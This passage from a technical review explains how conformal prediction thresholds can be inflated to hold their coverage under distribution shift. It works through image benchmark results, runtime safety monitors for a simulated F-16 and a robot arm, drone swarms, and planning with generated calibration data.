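The image study is closer to practice because nobody designed the shifts. Recht and co-authors built new test sets for the standard image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Published classifiers still had error rates 50% to 100% higher on the new sets. Cauchois and colleagues use both sets, along with QMNIST, which adds 50,000 handwritten digits to the MNIST benchmark.

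They train a ResNet-50 network, a common image classifier, on 70% of each original dataset and calibrate on the remaining 30%. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to a label. They average the results over 20 random splits.

| New test set | Images | Target | Ordinary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 | 95% | 88% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 90% | 80% |

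Ordinary conformal prediction sets missed the true label more than twice as often as the user had specified on CIFAR-10.1, and twice as often on ImageNetV2. These gaps are too large to be sampling error, since even with 2,000 images the standard error of measured coverage is below one percentage point. Coverage also fell below the requested level on QMNIST, where Cauchois and colleagues expected a milder failure because classifiers lose less accuracy on that dataset.

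The drops in coverage put a lower limit on the size of the shifts. A drop from 95% to 88% requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.052 between the score distributions, and a drop from 90% to 80% requires at least 0.056. The true divergences may be larger, because the scores can change in ways that do not affect coverage at these thresholds.

| Smallest divergence consistent with the measured drop | CIFAR-10.1 | ImageNetV2 |
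|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| KL | 0.038 | 0.044 |
| Total variation | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Inflated level at that chi-squared radius | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Inflated level at that KL radius | 98.9% | 96.6% |

The radius of 0.01 from the regression study would have been at least five times too small for either set. The total-variation rule would have failed on both. On CIFAR-10.1, the total-variation distance is at least 0.07, which exceeds the tolerated miscoverage of 0.05, so no finite threshold guarantees the target coverage. On ImageNetV2, the distance is at least about 0.10, equal to the tolerated miscoverage.

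Here, too, Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius from the calibration data. They compare the random directions with two faster methods, which use a regression or a classifier to find a direction with high scores. All three gave consistently higher coverage than the ordinary method, with sets that were not substantially larger. They show the exact values only in plots, and they report "more coverage" without saying that every method reached the target.

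The agreement between the three methods is encouraging, because each looks for a shift along a single direction in the inputs, and the new test sets probably did not arise from such a shift. The agreement suggests that the hardest parts of an existing dataset can indicate how much margin a new dataset will need. But three image collections are a small sample, and the thresholds would again have been the same without the divergence formula.

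### Monitoring an aircraft and a robot arm

Engineers often calibrate a safety monitor in simulation and then use it on a system that behaves slightly differently. Zhao and colleagues (2023) apply the inflation formula to this problem, using total variation as the f-divergence. The monitor observes the first part of a run, and a neural network predicts the rest. The monitor then calculates the margin by which the predicted run satisfies a safety rule. If the rule is that an aircraft must stay above 60 feet, the margin is its lowest altitude minus 60 feet.

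In the direct version of the method, the score is the predicted margin minus the true margin. Subtracting the inflated quantile of the calibration scores from a new prediction gives a lower bound on the true margin. If the bound is positive, the run satisfies the rule with at least the target probability, which is 80% in all the experiments.

A second version shows which part of a rule might fail. It simultaneously bounds the error of every predicted state, or of every condition in the rule, at all future times. The score is the largest of these errors after each is divided by a typical size.

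Using one maximum as the score allows a finite bound under larger distribution shifts. An earlier method divided the allowed 20% failure probability among the H predicted time steps. With 13 steps, each would receive only 1.5%, so there would be no finite bound for any total-variation radius above 0.015. A single score keeps the full 20%, so the limit on the radius remains 0.20.

| System and version | Radius | Level | Calibration runs | Rank used | Ordinary rank |
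|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 aircraft, both versions | 0.142 | 94.2% | 2,000 | 1,885 | 1,601 |
| Robot arm, direct | 0.051 | 85.1% | 1,500 | 1,278 | 1,201 |
| Robot arm, interpretable | 0.076 | 87.6% | 1,500 | 1,315 | 1,201 |

In a deliberately simple F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues simulated one flight and added independent noise to the altitude, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They repeated the experiment 50 times with 100 test flights each. With the direct version, only the inflated threshold achieved the desired 80% coverage.

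The inflated level is probably much higher than this shift requires, partly because Zhao and colleagues estimate the total variation separately for three scores and use the largest estimate for all of them. If the score were normal with mean zero and a standard deviation proportional to the noise, the ordinary threshold would still give about 76% coverage and the inflated one about 91%.

The interpretable version reached 80% coverage on the F-16 even without inflation, because bounding all the errors together makes it conservative. This part of the experiment therefore does not show that inflation is needed.

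The second system is a simulated Franka robot arm that picks up a small box, presents it to a human inspector and puts it down at a target position. It must not move the box too fast near the inspector. Both starting coordinates of the box are drawn uniformly from 0.40 to 0.60 metres in the calibration runs and from 0.41 to 0.61 metres in the test runs.

All versions of the robust method covered more than 80% of the test runs. The test is mild, since a total-variation distance of 0.051 can lower the coverage of the ordinary direct method by at most about five percentage points. With 200 test runs in each repetition, the standard deviation of measured coverage is nearly three points. The 50 repetitions are also not independent, because each draws 1,500 calibration runs from the 1,734 that remain after training, so any two share most of their calibration data.

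The starting positions also show why total variation suits this problem. Almost 10% of the test boxes start where no calibration box could have started, so the KL and chi-squared divergences between the runs are infinite. For whole runs, the experiment therefore violates Zhao and colleagues' assumption about unseen outcomes, but the guarantee still holds because the radius is below the tolerated miscoverage.

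An engineer could have derived a safe radius without any test runs. The two ranges of starting positions overlap over 95% of their length in each coordinate, so the total variation between them is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If the simulator otherwise works the same way, the distribution of any score can shift by at most that much in total variation. This radius would require a level of 89.75%, compared with 85.1% for the estimated radius. The calculation ignores the failed grasps, which Zhao and colleagues removed.

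Zhao and colleagues instead calculated scores on 800 calibration runs and 800 test runs, fitted smooth density curves to both sets of scores and measured the area between the curves. They state that they did this only to validate the algorithms, and that in practice the radius would be a tuning parameter. The experiments therefore show how the method performs when someone has already measured the shift, but not that an engineer could set the radius before deployment.

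### From one robot to a swarm of drones

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of robots. The rules can include conditions on the connections between robots, for example that each drone must always stay within a certain distance of another drone that meets some requirement.

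The test system is a simulated drone swarm that flies through 14 fixed obstacles. The drones' reference speed is 6 in the 1,000 calibration runs and 5.9 in the 500 test runs. The total variation is again estimated from the scores.

Adding drones does not make inflation harder. The direct version still produces one score per run, and the interpretable version takes the largest error over both drones and time. The monitor computes the threshold before the flight. During the flight, the direct version needs only the predicted margin and one subtraction.

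The radius is harder to choose. If each of five drones independently has a 5% chance of starting in a region that never occurred in calibration, the total variation distance between the starting positions of the two swarms is at least 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226. That is too large for any finite threshold at an 80% coverage target. The shift in the final score may be far smaller, because one number summarises the whole flight. For a large group, measuring the shift on the scores can therefore give a usable bound when measuring it on the starting positions gives none.

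The 2025 paper also returns to the F-16 example and compares the two forms of the interpretable version. Bounding the conditions in the rule gave lower coverage than bounding the predicted states, but both stayed above the 80% target. The lower coverage is an improvement because coverage above the target is unnecessarily cautious.

### Safe planning with generated environments

For large shifts, *When Environments Shift* instead tries to make the calibration data resemble the new environment before adding any margin. A generative model learns how prediction errors depend on an observable feature of the environment. During operation, the planner measures that feature, generates matching calibration scores and computes a threshold from them. The threshold only has to allow for the difference between the generated and real scores.

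The paper gives the f-divergence formula as one way to add this allowance, but its experiments use a Wasserstein distance, so the allowance is a fixed amount added to the threshold rather than a higher quantile level. The results support the general idea of a robust margin but do not test worst-case quantile inflation.

In the simulation, a vehicle driving along a two-lane corridor has to avoid two moving obstacles. The ten test environments differ in the lateral positions the obstacles head for. The generative model trains on five of these environments but not the other five. The observable feature is the obstacles' average sideways speed, and the target is 90% coverage of their paths.

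When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, calibrating on data from one fixed environment led to frequent safety violations, and calibrating on generated data without a margin led to fewer. The two variants that used generated data with a margin kept the target coverage in all ten environments and avoided almost all violations.

Repeated replanning reduced collisions even when coverage was poor, because the vehicle could correct its course. A low collision rate therefore does not show that coverage is valid. The extra computation is manageable. Planning alone takes about 42 milliseconds per step, and the total stays below half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated scores.

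The choice of distance suits these environments because the ranges of target positions in neighbouring environments touch but do not overlap. Total variation between the position distributions is therefore at its maximum of 1, and the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, although the obstacles have moved only slightly. An f-divergence ball could still work if its radius referred to the distributions of prediction errors, which can overlap even when the target positions do not. The experiments did not compare such a ball with one based on the chosen distance.
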